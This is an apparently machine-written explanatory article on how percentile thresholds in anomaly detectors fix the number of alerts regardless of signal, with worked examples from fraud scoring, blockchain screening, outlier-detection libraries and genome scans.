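# Percentile thresholds that flag a fixed share of cases whether or not a signal exists

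## What a percentile threshold fixes and what it leaves unknown

A percentile threshold is a cutoff that leaves a chosen share of a set of scores above it. Many detectors score cases by how suspicious they are. A bank's fraud system scores payments, for example, and a monitor on a language model scores conversations. A common way to turn these scores into decisions is to flag the top 1 or 5 percent and let the rest pass. This rule is simple and doesn't require knowing what a given score means, but it flags cases even when there is nothing to find.

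The CDC, the US public health agency, explains a percentile as the percentage of a reference population that an individual would equal or exceed. A child at the 95th percentile for weight weighs at least as much as 95 percent of the children in that population. For a detector, the reference set is the cases whose scores fix the cutoff, and the nominal rate, or alpha, is the share of those cases that the cutoff should flag. A cutoff at the 99th percentile has an alpha of 1 percent.

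If a computer draws 10,000 scores uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and flags the top 1 percent, the cutoff is near 0.99 and 100 scores are flagged, though none of them means anything. Each new draw also produces 100 flags, at different places in the list. The count in a report of "100 anomalies in 10,000 records" therefore follows from the threshold and the number of records, and an analyst can't use it to tell whether the data contain any real anomalies.

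### The rates and the equation that joins them

Suppose that some cases carry a signal, such as fraud. Prevalence is the share of all cases that have the signal, and the alert rate is the share of all cases that the threshold flags in use. The false positive rate is the share flagged among cases without the signal, and recall is the share flagged among cases with it. Precision is the share of flagged cases that have the signal. The last four are easy to confuse because they are all percentages that involve flagging, but each divides by a different group of cases.

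One equation connects them. Among N cases, N × prevalence have the signal, and the threshold flags a fraction of these equal to recall. The other N × (1 − prevalence) cases lack it, and the threshold flags a fraction equal to the false positive rate. Adding the two groups of flags and dividing by N gives

alert rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate.

Precision follows as prevalence × recall, divided by the alert rate.

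Epidemiologists have long used this equation backwards, to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review the method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Solved for prevalence, the equation reads

prevalence = (alert rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

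One example is a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 percent, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had a recall of 94.1 percent and a false positive rate of 3.1 percent. At that false positive rate, about 7 of 225 people would test positive even if nobody had the virus. The corrected estimate of prevalence is 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the survey's 12 positives are compatible with almost no infection. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, which was estimated from one false positive among 32 uninfected people.

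The formula breaks down when recall equals the false positive rate, because the denominator is then zero. As Edwards and colleagues point out, the share of positive results is in that case the same at every prevalence and carries no information about it. This is the situation of a useless score. Call a score useless if cases with the signal and cases without it have the same spread of scores. Any cutoff then flags the same fraction of both groups. If the reference set has that spread too, the fraction is alpha, and the equation becomes

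alert rate = prevalence × alpha + (1 − prevalence) × alpha = alpha.

Prevalence drops out. A useless score cut at the top 1 percent flags 1 percent of cases when nothing is wrong and 1 percent when half the cases are fraudulent, and its precision is simply the prevalence. A standard summary of how well a score separates the groups is the AUROC, the chance that a random case with the signal outscores a random case without it. For a useless score it is 0.5, the value of guessing. (Shuffling the labels makes any score useless in this sense, which is why researchers use it as a control.)

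Suppose 0.5 percent of 100,000 cases have the signal, and a good score catches 95 percent of them at a threshold set on signal-free data with an alpha of 1 percent. It flags 475 of the 500 cases with the signal and 995 of the 99,500 without it. Those 1,470 flags give an alert rate of 1.47 percent and a precision of about 32 percent. The useless score flags 5 of the 500 and the same number of the rest, 995, for an alert rate of 1 percent and a precision of 0.5 percent. The good score is about 65 times as precise but raises less than 1.5 times as many alerts.

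The same arithmetic at other prevalences, with alpha at 1 percent and the good score's recall at 95 percent:

| Prevalence | Alert rate, good score | Precision, good score | Alert rate, useless score | Precision, useless score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 1.47% | 32.3% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 5.70% | 83.3% | 1% | 5% |
| 50% | 48.0% | 99.0% | 1% | 50% |

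An alert rate close to alpha does not show that a score is useless, either. When one case in 10,000 has the signal, an excellent detector and a random number generator raise almost the same number of alerts. The last row matters when reading published results. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), a paper on monitors that look for abuse of AI systems, warns that benchmarks set prevalence by design, far above any rate in deployment, so measures based on precision are a poor guide to how a monitor will perform in use. The same detector, at the same threshold, can have a precision of 99 percent on a test set that is half misuse and below 1 percent on real traffic.

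So far we have assumed that setting alpha to 1 percent gives a false positive rate of 1 percent. Whether it does depends on where the reference set came from.

### A batch that sets its own threshold

The reference set is often the batch being judged. For example, an analyst scores 10,000 cases and flags the top 100. The alert rate is then alpha, here 1%, whatever the cases contain. If the batch includes 50 frauds that score above everything else, the rule still flags 100 cases, and the frauds displace 50 harmless cases that would otherwise have been flagged. If it includes 300 such frauds, the rule flags only 100 of them and misses the other 200.

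A percentile threshold fixes the total number of flagged cases, so a better score can change only the mix of real and false cases among them. Suppose the threshold for the good score in the worked example is set from the 100,000 cases themselves. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves, the cutoff rises a little, recall falls slightly to about 92 percent, and about 460 of the 1,000 flagged cases are real. The useless score also flags 1,000 cases, of which about 5 are real, so an observer who has only the count cannot tell the two scores apart.

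Korolev (2026), in *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale*, scores every address on five blockchains by how closely its behaviour resembles that of known criminal infrastructure, and sets each chain's threshold from the scores of all its addresses. On Ethereum, which has 323 million addresses, the 1 percent threshold flags 3,231,393. Korolev calls the 1 percent an alert rate rather than a false positive rate, because nobody knows how many of the addresses are criminal. The threshold falls between 0.56 and 0.62 on four of the chains, but at 0.0486 on Gnosis, the smallest, where nearly all the scores are close to zero. It still flags 1 percent of the addresses on Gnosis, or 96,644, including addresses with scores far below the thresholds on the other chains.

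A percentile threshold fixes the number of flags regardless of what the scores detect, as a study of buses in the Brazilian city of Niterói shows. In *Detecting bus delays and service anomalies in Niterói*, Germano and Campelo (2026) trained autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then try to rebuild it, on the GPS traces of 22,605 trips. Trips that a network rebuilt badly got high anomaly scores. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, two networks of different designs each had to flag 1,131 trips, but only 705 trips were on both lists. Rainfall was one of the inputs, and the flags at first seemed to track disruption by rain, with 12.2 percent of trips flagged in rainy hours and 4.4 percent in dry hours. When Germano and Campelo retrained without rainfall, the figures became 5.4 and 5.0 percent, a difference well within chance, while the overall share of flagged trips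 stayed at 5 percent. They concluded that they had no confirmed instance of the score detecting a real disruption of service.

### Signal-free data as the reference

The alternative is to set the threshold beforehand on separate data that contain no signal. Suppose the threshold is the 100th highest score among 10,000 harmless cases. A new batch of 10,000 harmless cases from the same source will produce about 100 flags, typically within about 14 of that number, because chance affects both the new scores and the threshold. If the new batch contains 50 frauds and recall is 95 percent, about 147 cases will be flagged. The flag rate can now change with the signal, so counting flags above the expected number becomes a possible test for a signal.

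Alpha fixes the false positive rate here. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* adopts the method because a company can set the threshold from harmless traffic alone, and the false positive rate on such traffic then stays the same however common misuse is. When misuse is rare, a limit on false positives is also nearly a limit on all alerts, as the second row of the table shows.

The guarantee holds only if the reference set is clean. If 50 unnoticed frauds were among the 10,000 reference cases and took the top 50 places, only 50 harmless cases would lie above the cutoff, and the false positive rate would be about 0.5 percent instead of 1. The new data also have to resemble the reference set. *DANTE* (2026), which describes a search for unusual disturbances in data from the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO, sets a threshold at the 99th percentile of 150,000 vetted stretches of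 recording. By construction, 1 percent of those stretches exceed it, but the paper states that this does not by itself establish a false positive rate on new data.

The gap can be large even between collections that look alike. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), each monitor's threshold flagged 1 percent of 10,000 ordinary messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0 to 3.6 percent of messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another such collection. Someone who did not suspect a shift and put those alert rates into the Rogan-Gladen formula, with a recall of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, would infer that 1.1 to 2.8 percent of the messages were harmful, even if none were. A rise in alerts above alpha is evidence that something differs from the reference set, but the equation cannot be used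 to determine whether the difference is the signal.

### Frozen and rolling references

Whoever runs a detector must decide whether to update the reference set as data change over time. Children's growth charts show what can happen when it stays fixed. In the United States, a child counts as having obesity when their body mass index (BMI) is at or above the 95th percentile for their age and sex. That percentile is based mostly on children measured in national surveys between 1963 and 1980. Noiman, Fryar and colleagues (2026) report in *Prevalence of Overweight, Obesity, and Severe Obesity Among Children and Adolescents* that 5.2 percent of children met this threshold in 1971–1974, close to the nominal 5 percent. The share rose to 10.0 percent by 1988–1994 and 21.1 percent in 2021–2023.

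If the CDC had recalculated the percentile for each new generation, the share of children classified as having obesity would have stayed at 5 percent. The CDC gives this as a reason for not updating the charts, since doing so would have hidden the increase in obesity over recent decades. It faced the same choice when it first built the charts, and left out the 1988–1994 survey weights for children aged six and over. These children were heavier than those in earlier surveys, so including them would have raised the 95th percentile and classified fewer children as having obesity.

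A rolling window instead recalculates the threshold continually from recent cases. There is good reason for this, as *Segmented Confidence Sequences and Multi-Scale Adaptive Confidence Segments for Anomaly Detection* (2025) explains. A static percentile threshold assumes that the data keep the same distribution, so it flags normal cases when the data drift for harmless reasons. But a rolling window also treats any lasting change as normal, whatever its cause.

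A hypothetical bank handles 1,000 payments a day and sets its threshold each morning at the top 1 percent of scores from the previous 30 days. On a normal day it gets about 10 alerts. Then a fraud scheme begins that accounts for 50 of each day's payments, all scoring higher than any honest payment. On day 1 the bank gets about 60 alerts, 50 of them real. By the morning of day 7, the window contains 300 fraudulent payments, which is 1 percent of its 30,000, so all the payments above the threshold are fraudulent. From then on, the threshold rises into the range of the fraud scores, and the bank misses more of the fraud. On day 13 it catches about 25 of the day's 50 fraudulent payments. From day 31, when the window no longer includes any days from before the scheme, it catches about 10. The alert rate is back to its original 1 percent, but recall has fallen from 100 percent to 20 percent.

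Oceanographers disagree over the same choice when they define marine heatwaves, which are periods of unusually warm water at the sea surface. *Projecting Impacts of Marine Heatwaves and Their Effects on Long‐Term Changes* (Guibourd de Luzinais, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) summarises what earlier studies projected for this century under high emissions. Most of the ocean would be in an almost permanent heatwave by 2070 if the baseline is fixed, but the frequency, length and intensity of heatwaves would change only slightly if the baseline moves. Both results are valid, because the fixed baseline suits species that cannot adapt to warming, while the moving one suits species that can adapt and are shocked only by departures from a slowly warming normal. But a reader who sees only the second result, and does not know how the baseline moves, could take it to mean that the sea is not getting much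 warmer.

Disease surveillance has partial remedies. *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* describes alarms that compare each day with a 50-day baseline ending 10 days earlier, so that the first days of an outbreak do not immediately raise the threshold for the days after. It also filters suspected outbreaks out of the baseline. These alarms set the threshold at a number of standard deviations rather than a percentile, but the bank could apply both methods to its own window. A 10-day gap would only delay the decline in its recall by 10 days. Filtering could prevent the decline, but alarms would continue over any harmless change that the filter wrongly removed as fraud.

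### Cutoffs at a fixed value

A threshold can also be a fixed value rather than a percentile. For example, a laboratory might flag every water sample with more than 10 micrograms of lead per litre. Out of 1,000 samples, it would flag none if all were clean, but might flag 400 if a supply pipe had corroded. A rule that flagged the top 1 percent by lead content would flag 10 samples in both cases. With the fixed cutoff, the laboratory can learn something from the number of alerts, even when there are none.

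In Korolev's figures, the 1 percent threshold on the Base chain is a score of 0.5754. On Gnosis, a lower cutoff of 0.5431 flags 9,665 addresses, so the Base threshold would flag at most that many of the 96,644 that Gnosis's own percentile flags. Whether that would be an improvement depends on whether a score of 0.5754 means the same thing on both chains. The general weakness of fixed thresholds is that they depend on the score having a stable meaning. A measurement in micrograms of lead has one, but a neural network's output often does not, and it may shift whenever someone retrains the network.

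In the bus study, both the kind of cutoff and the scale of the score mattered. On 22 March the GPS feed nearly failed, recording about 66,000 data points instead of the half million of a normal Sunday. The percentile cutoff over all trips flagged 5.7 percent of that day's trips, barely above its overall 5 percent, because most of its flags fell on bus lines that the network always reconstructed badly. Germano and Campelo then tried a cutoff at 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, the point that 5 percent of a bell curve exceeds. It flagged 10.3 percent of trips on the bad day and 6.8 percent overall. When they first rescaled each score against the usual values for its bus line, the same cutoff flagged 29.3 percent on the bad day and 6.1 percent overall. Most of the improvement came from the rescaling, and it was an improvement in detecting a faulty data feed rather than disrupted bus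 service.

A percentile threshold becomes a fixed value once an analyst computes it on a reference set and stops updating it. Any share of later data may then exceed it, including none. The BMI cutoff was set at the 95th percentile of a reference set and then kept fixed, so 21.1 percent of children can be above it.

### What a percentile does deliver

People who run detectors usually know that a percentile threshold does not measure how many real cases exist, and they choose it for other reasons. Germano and Campelo call their 5 percent an "inspection budget". It flags about 57 trips a day, which a person can review, and they had no record of true disruptions from which to set a different rate. Korolev argues similarly that a compliance team that screens with the threshold that scores best on a validation measure still does not know how many alerts to expect.

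The need is clearest in computer security. Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017), in *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, worked with about 2,500 detectors on one network, which together produced some 2 million scores in five hours. At that volume, a slightly loose threshold can raise tens of thousands of alerts an hour, more than analysts can read or downstream programs and storage can handle. When attention is limited, ranking cases and reviewing the highest is a reasonable policy even if the score is only moderately good, provided nobody later reports the preset number of flagged cases as a finding.

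Tied scores can make a percentile threshold flag more or fewer cases than intended, so even the workload is not guaranteed. On Base, a threshold set to flag one address in 10,000 should have flagged about 13,141 addresses but flagged 281, because many addresses shared the score at which the threshold fell. Ties at the highest score have the opposite effect. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* implies that if 3 percent of harmless cases share the highest possible score, no threshold that flags anything can have a false positive rate below 3 percent. Because ties can change the number of flags, Korolev prints the actual number beside every nominal rate.

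A percentile threshold can also bound the error, which is a stronger guarantee than a fixed workload. The detectors that Bridges and colleagues studied use a probability model of normal traffic. For each event they compute a p-value, the probability under the model of an event at least as unlikely as the one observed, and raise an alert when it falls below a chosen level. Bridges and colleagues prove that if new events follow the model, the expected number of alerts is at most that level times the number of events. At a level of 1 in 10,000, two million events should give no more than 200 alerts on average. The bound holds for any distribution, so the same level can be used for all 2,500 detectors, including those whose models change as data arrive.

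Because the bound applies to traffic that fits the model, a burst of strange events can still push the alert rate above it. This could not happen if the threshold were calculated separately from each batch. When Bridges and colleagues applied the method to another group's detector, which fits a bell curve to network traffic every 30 seconds, they could not keep alerts to the chosen rate. They took this as evidence that the bell curve described the traffic badly.

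## Outlier detectors that are told how many outliers to report

Two popular Python libraries, scikit-learn and PyOD, let an analyst set in advance what share of the data an outlier detector will flag. Both call this setting contamination and define it as the proportion of outliers in the data set. If the analyst enters 0.1, the detector flags the most unusual 10 percent of its training data, even if the data contain no outliers.

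### How the two detectors score a point

Isolation Forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, works by cutting up the data at random. As the documentation for scikit-learn's *IsolationForest* describes it, the algorithm picks a random feature, picks a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum, and splits the data there. It repeats this until each point is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. A point far from the rest usually ends up alone after few splits. By default the library builds 100 trees, each from at most 256 points, and averages each point's path length, which is the number of splits plus an allowance for points that the tree left unseparated. The 2008 paper turns the average into a score between 0 and 1:

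score = 2^(−average path length / c)

Here c is the expected path length in a random tree of that size, about 10.2 for 256 points. A point whose average path length equals c scores 0.5, and a shorter average path gives a higher score.

Local Outlier Factor (LOF) compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. Scikit-learn's *LocalOutlierFactor* estimates density from the distances to a point's nearest neighbours, 20 by default, according to its documentation. A point inside an even cluster has an LOF close to 1, while a point whose surroundings are a third as dense as its neighbours' has an LOF of about 3. A point at a given distance from its neighbours can therefore be an outlier beside a tight cluster but an ordinary member of a loose one.

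### From contamination to a cutoff

Both scores are continuous, so something has to turn them into labels. With a numeric contamination, the steps are:

1. The analyst sets contamination to 0.1, say, and fits the detector to 10,000 points.
2. The detector scores those same 10,000 points.
3. The library finds the value that the most abnormal 10 percent of the scores exceed, and stores it as the threshold.
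4. It labels the 1,000 points beyond the threshold as outliers. If the analyst later supplies new data, it compares their scores with the stored threshold.

scikit-learn reverses the sign of the scores, so that lower means more abnormal, and subtracts the threshold from each one. A negative result then means "outlier". This looks like an absolute verdict, but with a numeric contamination it means only that the point fell within the chosen share. A programmer writing as Rayne was puzzled by an older version of the code, which compared scores with the percentile without subtracting it first. Rayne had assumed that only negative scores counted as anomalies. But with ten scores from 0.5 down to −0.3 and a contamination of 0.9, the code would flag nine of them, including the one at 0.4.

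scikit-learn's default contamination was 0.1 until version 0.22, which changed it to "auto", a setting that puts the cutoff at a fixed score. That score is 0.5 for Isolation Forest, on the scale of the 2008 paper, and 1.5 for LOF. PyOD's *API CheatSheet* still gives 0.1 as the default in the base class, and more than 40 detectors inherit from that class, according to PyOD's *Tabular Detectors*. Neither library lets an analyst who believes the data are clean set contamination to 0.

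The old default caused confusion. In 2018 a programmer ran LOF on about 100,000 two-dimensional points, changing the number of neighbours each time, and asked on a question-and-answer site why 10 percent of the points always came out as outliers. The programmer had thought that the algorithm worked out the number of outliers by itself, but another user pointed to the default contamination of 0.1. Changing the number of neighbours changes the scores, so the 10,000 flagged points may well have differed from run to run even though their number stayed the same. OATS, another open-source library, flags the top 5 percent by default when it uses percentile thresholds, and its code includes the warning that the "user is guaranteed to have outlier predictions".

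### Clean data, and new data under an old cutoff

Suppose an analyst draws 10,000 points from a two-dimensional bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, adds no outliers, and uses a detector that ranks points exactly by their distance from the centre, as Isolation Forest does approximately. The share of points farther than r from the centre is exp(−r²/2). With contamination set to 0.1, the cutoff is at a distance of 2.15 and the detector flags 1,000 points. With contamination set to 0.01, the cutoff is at 3.03 and the detector flags 100. The flagged points came from the same distribution as the rest, and 900 of them changed labels only because the analyst changed the setting.

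The "auto" setting lets the count vary, but it can still flag points in clean data. The outermost points of a bell curve usually take fewer splits to isolate than the average for a random tree, so Isolation Forest scores some of them above 0.5. With LOF, by contrast, a cutoff of 1.5 may flag no points if they are spread evenly over a region, because nearly all of them then have an LOF close to 1.

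The count can also vary when the analyst keeps the old cutoff and scores new data. If the cutoff is 2.15 and another 10,000 points come from the same bell curve, the detector will flag about 1,000 of them, typically give or take about 42. It will flag about 270 if the new points are spread 20 percent less widely, and about 2,020 if they are spread 20 percent more widely. None of these batches contains outliers, and the count changes only because the spread does. If the analyst instead refits the detector to each batch, the count is 1,000 every time, so the analyst doesn't notice the change in spread.

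Which of these happens depends on an easily overlooked detail of the code. In scikit-learn, LOF by default labels only the batch it was fitted to. Scoring new data requires a separate "novelty" mode, and the documentation warns against using that mode on the training data, because each training point would then count as one of its own neighbours.

### Estimating the share instead of assuming it

If contamination is supposed to be the true share of outliers, analysts need to estimate that share. Labels for part of the data would help, but analysts often use these detectors because they have none. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) describes a harder case, in which labels exist but are suspect. The study reports Isolation Forest's results over a full span of contamination values because there was no basis for choosing just one. This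 shows readers how much the output depends on the setting, but leaves the true share unknown.

In *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2023) tried to estimate the share of outliers from unlabelled data alone. Ten detectors, including Isolation Forest and LOF, first score every point, so each point has a list of ten scores. A statistical model then sorts these lists into clusters, without fixing the number of clusters in advance. The method ranks the clusters from most to least anomalous, placing those with high average scores and little spread higher. It estimates the probability that the top cluster is anomalous, then the probability that the second is anomalous if the first is, and so on down the ranking. Finally, it combines these probabilities with the cluster sizes to give a probability distribution for the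 share of outliers.

The method assumes that each cluster is either all normal or all anomalous, and that outliers make up no more than 25 percent of the data. The user also supplies two probabilities, each 1 percent by default: that the data contain no anomalies, and that more than 15 percent of the data are anomalous. The method adjusts its formula to match them, so the probability of no anomalies stays at about 1 percent however clean the data look, and the estimate, which is the average of the distribution, is normally above zero. However, if the top cluster is so large that the method cannot match the user's probabilities after 100 attempts, it appears to set the estimate to 0. Clean data that form one big cluster might trigger this, but Perini and colleagues do not report a test on clean data.

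The tests covered 20 benchmark datasets and two sets of sensor readings from wind turbines, where the anomalies were icing on the blades. The method's average error in estimating the share of outliers was 2.6 percentage points, against 3.3 for the best of 21 other methods. The true share fell within the predicted ranges about as often as it should have, and that frequency was never more than 10 percentage points off. An error of 2.6 points is still large when outliers are rare. If 3 percent of the data are outliers, an estimate of 5.6 percent nearly doubles the number of flags.

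The improvement in the flags was smaller. Perini and colleagues measured it with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and compared each method with a cutoff set at the true share. The average relative loss in F1 was 0.117 for their method and 0.131 for the runner-up, with a standard deviation of about 0.23 for both. In a quarter of cases the estimated share gave a better F1 score than the true one, because the detectors had ranked some normal points above real anomalies. Such ranking errors limit how much it helps to know the right number of outliers.

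### Rules that read the shape of the scores

PyThresh, a library designed to work with PyOD, offers more than 30 methods that replace the contamination setting. They work from the scores alone, so a useless score with a long upper tail can produce flags just as a good one can. What a method does on clean data depends on the shape it assumes for clean scores. The table compares some of these methods, as described in PyThresh's *All Models*, with the rules already discussed.

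| Rule | Where the cutoff falls | Main assumption | Can it flag nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric contamination | At a percentile of the training scores | The analyst knows the share of outliers | Not on the training data, unless scores tie |
| LOF with "auto" | At an LOF of 1.5 | A density one third below the neighbours' is abnormal | Yes |
| Perini and colleagues | At the estimated share | Each cluster is all normal or all anomalous | Apparently, through a fallback |
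| GESD | At the lowest score that a series of tests finds extreme | Clean scores follow a bell curve | Yes |
| Chauvenet's criterion | Where a bell curve predicts half a score beyond the cutoff | Clean scores follow a bell curve | Yes |
| Interquartile rule | At the third quartile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range | Clean scores have a short upper tail | Yes |
| MIXMOD | Where two fitted distributions are equally likely | The scores come from two groups | Unlikely, as it always fits two groups |

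GESD comes closest to testing whether there are any outliers at all. Its null hypothesis is that there are none. It removes the highest score, tests whether that score was too extreme, and repeats with the remaining scores. In PyThresh's source code, several methods also have a fallback that warns the user and labels all the training data as normal if the method's criterion is not met.

The classic form of Chauvenet's criterion sets the cutoff so that, among N clean scores from a bell curve, an average of 0.5 lie above it. It would flag nothing in about 60 percent of clean batches. PyThresh's default version replaces N with an "effective" number of scores, which can be much smaller. If that number were 50, the rule would flag about 1 percent of clean scores however many there were, so the rate would again be fixed in advance.

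The share of scores that the interquartile rule flags depends on the shape of their distribution. The interquartile range is the distance between the first and third quartiles, the points below which 25 and 75 percent of scores lie. The rule flags no scores if they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 0.35 percent if they follow a bell curve. In the two-dimensional example with no outliers, it flags about 103 of 10,000 points if the score is distance from the centre, but about 481 if the score is distance squared. Squaring leaves the ranking unchanged, so a percentile threshold would flag the same points either way. The interquartile rule has no preset rate, but how many points it flags in clean data depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

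PyThresh's *Benchmarks* tests these methods on 16 datasets, with scores from six detectors on each. It compares them with PyOD's default contamination of 10 percent and with one picked at random between 1 and 20 percent. Many of the methods did better than the random pick, and MIXMOD did best overall. The page also reports that all of them tend to overestimate the share of outliers, and advises users to check how much a method has flagged. Since the benchmark datasets all contain outliers, the results can't show how often a method correctly reports none. MIXMOD assumes the data contain two groups, which was true in every test, so its first place is weak evidence of how it would do on data without outliers.

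### Detectors that tolerate a wrong setting

There is some evidence that the exact setting matters less than all this effort suggests. In *Impact of Inaccurate Contamination Ratio on Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Nkashama and colleagues (2024) gave wrong contamination values to Isolation Forest, LOF and the one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data. They used six datasets covering network attacks, credit card fraud and heart recordings. They expected accuracy to peak at the true value, but in most cases it did not, and some wrong values improved accuracy. The expected pattern appeared for all three detectors on the credit card data and for Isolation Forest on one of the network datasets.

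The work is preliminary, and it measures accuracy on test sets in which normal and anomalous cases are about equally common. On such sets, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of normal cases that are not flagged. If a looser cutoff raises the false positive rate from 5 to 10 percent, accuracy falls by at most 2.5 points, and it does not fall if recall also rises by 5 points. In a stream of 100,000 cases with only 100 anomalies, the same change raises false alarms from about 5,000 to about 10,000, too large an increase in a reviewer's workload to call the detector tolerant of the wrong setting.

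The result also doesn't show whether the data contain any anomalies. In Isolation Forest and LOF, the contamination setting changes the cutoff but not the ranking. Stable accuracy on a half-anomalous test set suggests that the ranking separates the two groups well enough for several cutoffs to work. The number of flags still doesn't estimate the number of anomalies, and every test set in the study contained anomalies.

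Several of the same researchers have since tried to do without the contamination ratio. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) calls the ratio "practically impossible to estimate accurately" where data change and may come from attackers. The method trains an autoencoder and records how closely it reconstructs each point over the early rounds of training. Anomalies tend to have unusual trajectories, so a second detector picks out points with such trajectories, and the method deletes them before the final model is trained. F1 scores improved by an average of 11.2 percent across eight models and ten datasets. The method doesn't need the true ratio, but the second detector still needs a cutoff between usual and unusual trajectories. The paper treats points beyond that cutoff as harmful noise, although it acknowledges that rare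 cases can carry useful information.

### A budget of alerts on 835 million addresses

The best argument for a fixed rate treats contamination as a limit on work rather than a description of the data. Korolev does this in the blockchain screen, where the percentile sets a "screening budget" rather than a false positive rate. Estimating the percentile from a sample proved too imprecise for that purpose. At a budget of 0.1 percent, using a sample instead of scanning every address changed the number of alerts by thousands on Ethereum alone.

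Tied scores are the main practical problem with a fixed alert budget, because no cutoff can separate cases that have the same score. Suppose that 30 of 10,000 cases score above 0.9 and another 400 score exactly 0.9. An analyst with a budget of 100 alerts can get 30 by excluding the ties or 430 by including them, but not 100. Duplicate records cause ties in Isolation Forest, because identical points follow the same path through every tree and receive the same score.

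On the Base chain, ties reduced the number of flags from about 13,141 to 281, so at least 12,860 addresses must have shared the score at the threshold. The actual alert rate was about one address in 468,000. Recall on Base was 85 percent at the 0.1 percent budget but 37 percent at this stricter one, so a reader who assumed the detector had used its full budget would greatly underestimate its performance at strict cutoffs. Korolev therefore warns against comparing recall across chains by nominal rate alone. Choosing at random among the tied addresses would have filled the budget, but the choice would carry no information about which of them were criminal.

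A budget is only worth having if the ranking is better than chance, and this can be tested without knowing the prevalence. Dividing precision by prevalence gives the improvement over picking cases at random, and the equation for precision in the previous section reduces this to

precision / prevalence = recall / alert rate.

On Base, the detector flagged 0.1 percent of addresses and caught 86 percent of the known criminal addresses held back for testing. If those test addresses are typical of all criminal addresses on the chain, a flagged address is about 860 times as likely to be criminal as one picked at random. A reviewer with time for only a few cases should start with the flagged ones.

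Two scores can also differ in recall when they produce the same number of alerts. In one test at the 0.1 percent budget, a graph model had a recall of 93 percent, while a simpler model that used only the features of each address, without the graph of transactions between addresses, had a recall of 84 percent.

Korolev also checked the screen against 68 public designations in outside registries. At the 0.1 percent budget, it flagged 40 of them, 152 times as many as expected from flagging the same number of cases at random. This supports the ranking, but it doesn't show that the screen would have flagged these cases before they were designated, and Korolev does not present it as a backtest.

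Even with a ranking this good, precision is unknown. If one Base address in 10,000 were criminal, about 8.6 percent of the 131,410 addresses flagged at the 0.1 percent budget would be criminal. If one in 100,000 were criminal, under 1 percent of the flagged addresses would be. A compliance team would have to investigate some of the flagged addresses to find out which rate was closer.

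## Genome scans and telescope searches: the same cut without and with a measured null

Geneticists also use percentile thresholds to study natural selection. They look for places in a genome where a useful mutation spread recently, such as the genes that early farmers favoured when they domesticated maize. In a genome scan, they compute a statistic at each of thousands of loci, or short stretches of DNA, and treat the most extreme 1 or 5 percent as likely targets of selection. The reference set is the genome under study, so the number of flagged loci is again fixed in advance.

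### Why every genome has a tail

When a useful mutation spreads, it carries the neighbouring DNA with it. Individuals then differ less than usual around that site, and the remaining differences tend to be rare in the population because most of them arose after the mutation spread. Scans look for this pattern with statistics such as diversity, which is the average number of differences between two copies of a locus, and Tajima's D. Tajima's D compares that average with a second estimate of diversity, based on how many positions vary, and is negative when rare variants are unusually common. A low value of either statistic can be a sign that a useful mutation has spread.

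Loci also differ without selection. Chance determines which individuals leave descendants, so all the copies of one locus may share a recent ancestor while the copies of another trace back much further. A bottleneck, a temporary drop in population size, can exaggerate these differences and make them look like effects of selection. Geneticists could simulate the population's history to learn what values to expect without selection, but they seldom know the history well enough. Many therefore skip the simulation and compare the loci with each other. They argue that a population's history affects all loci in a similar way, whereas selection acts on particular ones, so selected loci should stand out.

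That makes the tail a reasonable place to look for selected loci, but it doesn't mean that most loci there are selected. Kelley, Madeoy and colleagues point out in *Genomic signatures of positive selection in humans* (2006) that extreme values also arise under neutrality, meaning without selection. Tang (2007) adds that we cannot tell from a list of outliers how much recent selection there has been across the genome.

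### What one cutoff catches in simulated genomes

Nobody knows which loci are selected in real data, so Teshima, Coop and Przeworski (2006), in *How reliable are empirical genomic scans for selective sweeps?*, simulated genomes with known selected loci. Their maize population shrank from 450,000 to less than 1 percent of that size 7,500 generations ago, and recovered 2,800 generations later. Strong selection, with a coefficient of 5 percent, began when the population shrank. It acted either on a new mutation or on a previously neutral variant that 5 percent of gene copies already carried.

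The human model represented populations outside sub-Saharan Africa. In it, a population of 11,000 shrank to a tenth of its size for 800 generations. Selection with a coefficient of 1 percent began just afterwards, about 30,000 years ago. For comparison, Teshima and colleagues also ran a human model in which the population never shrank.

For each setting, they built 100 data sets of 1,000 loci, placed a chosen share of the loci near a selected site, and flagged the loci with the lowest values of each statistic. They then measured the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged loci that are neutral (1 minus precision), and the miss rate, which is the share of selected loci that the scan does not flag (1 minus recall). The table gives their results for a 1 percent cutoff when 50 of the 1,000 loci are selected. The last column is calculated from the false discovery rate.

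| Model | Statistic | False discovery rate | Miss rate | Selected loci among the 10 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize, new mutation | Diversity | 1.9% | 80.4% | 9.8 |
| Maize, new mutation | Tajima's D | 30.5% | 86.1% | 7.0 |
| Maize, existing variant | Diversity | 33.4% | 86.7% | 6.7 |
| Maize, existing variant | Tajima's D | 70.4% | 94.1% | 3.0 |
| Humans, bottleneck, new mutation | Diversity | 21% | 84% | 7.9 |
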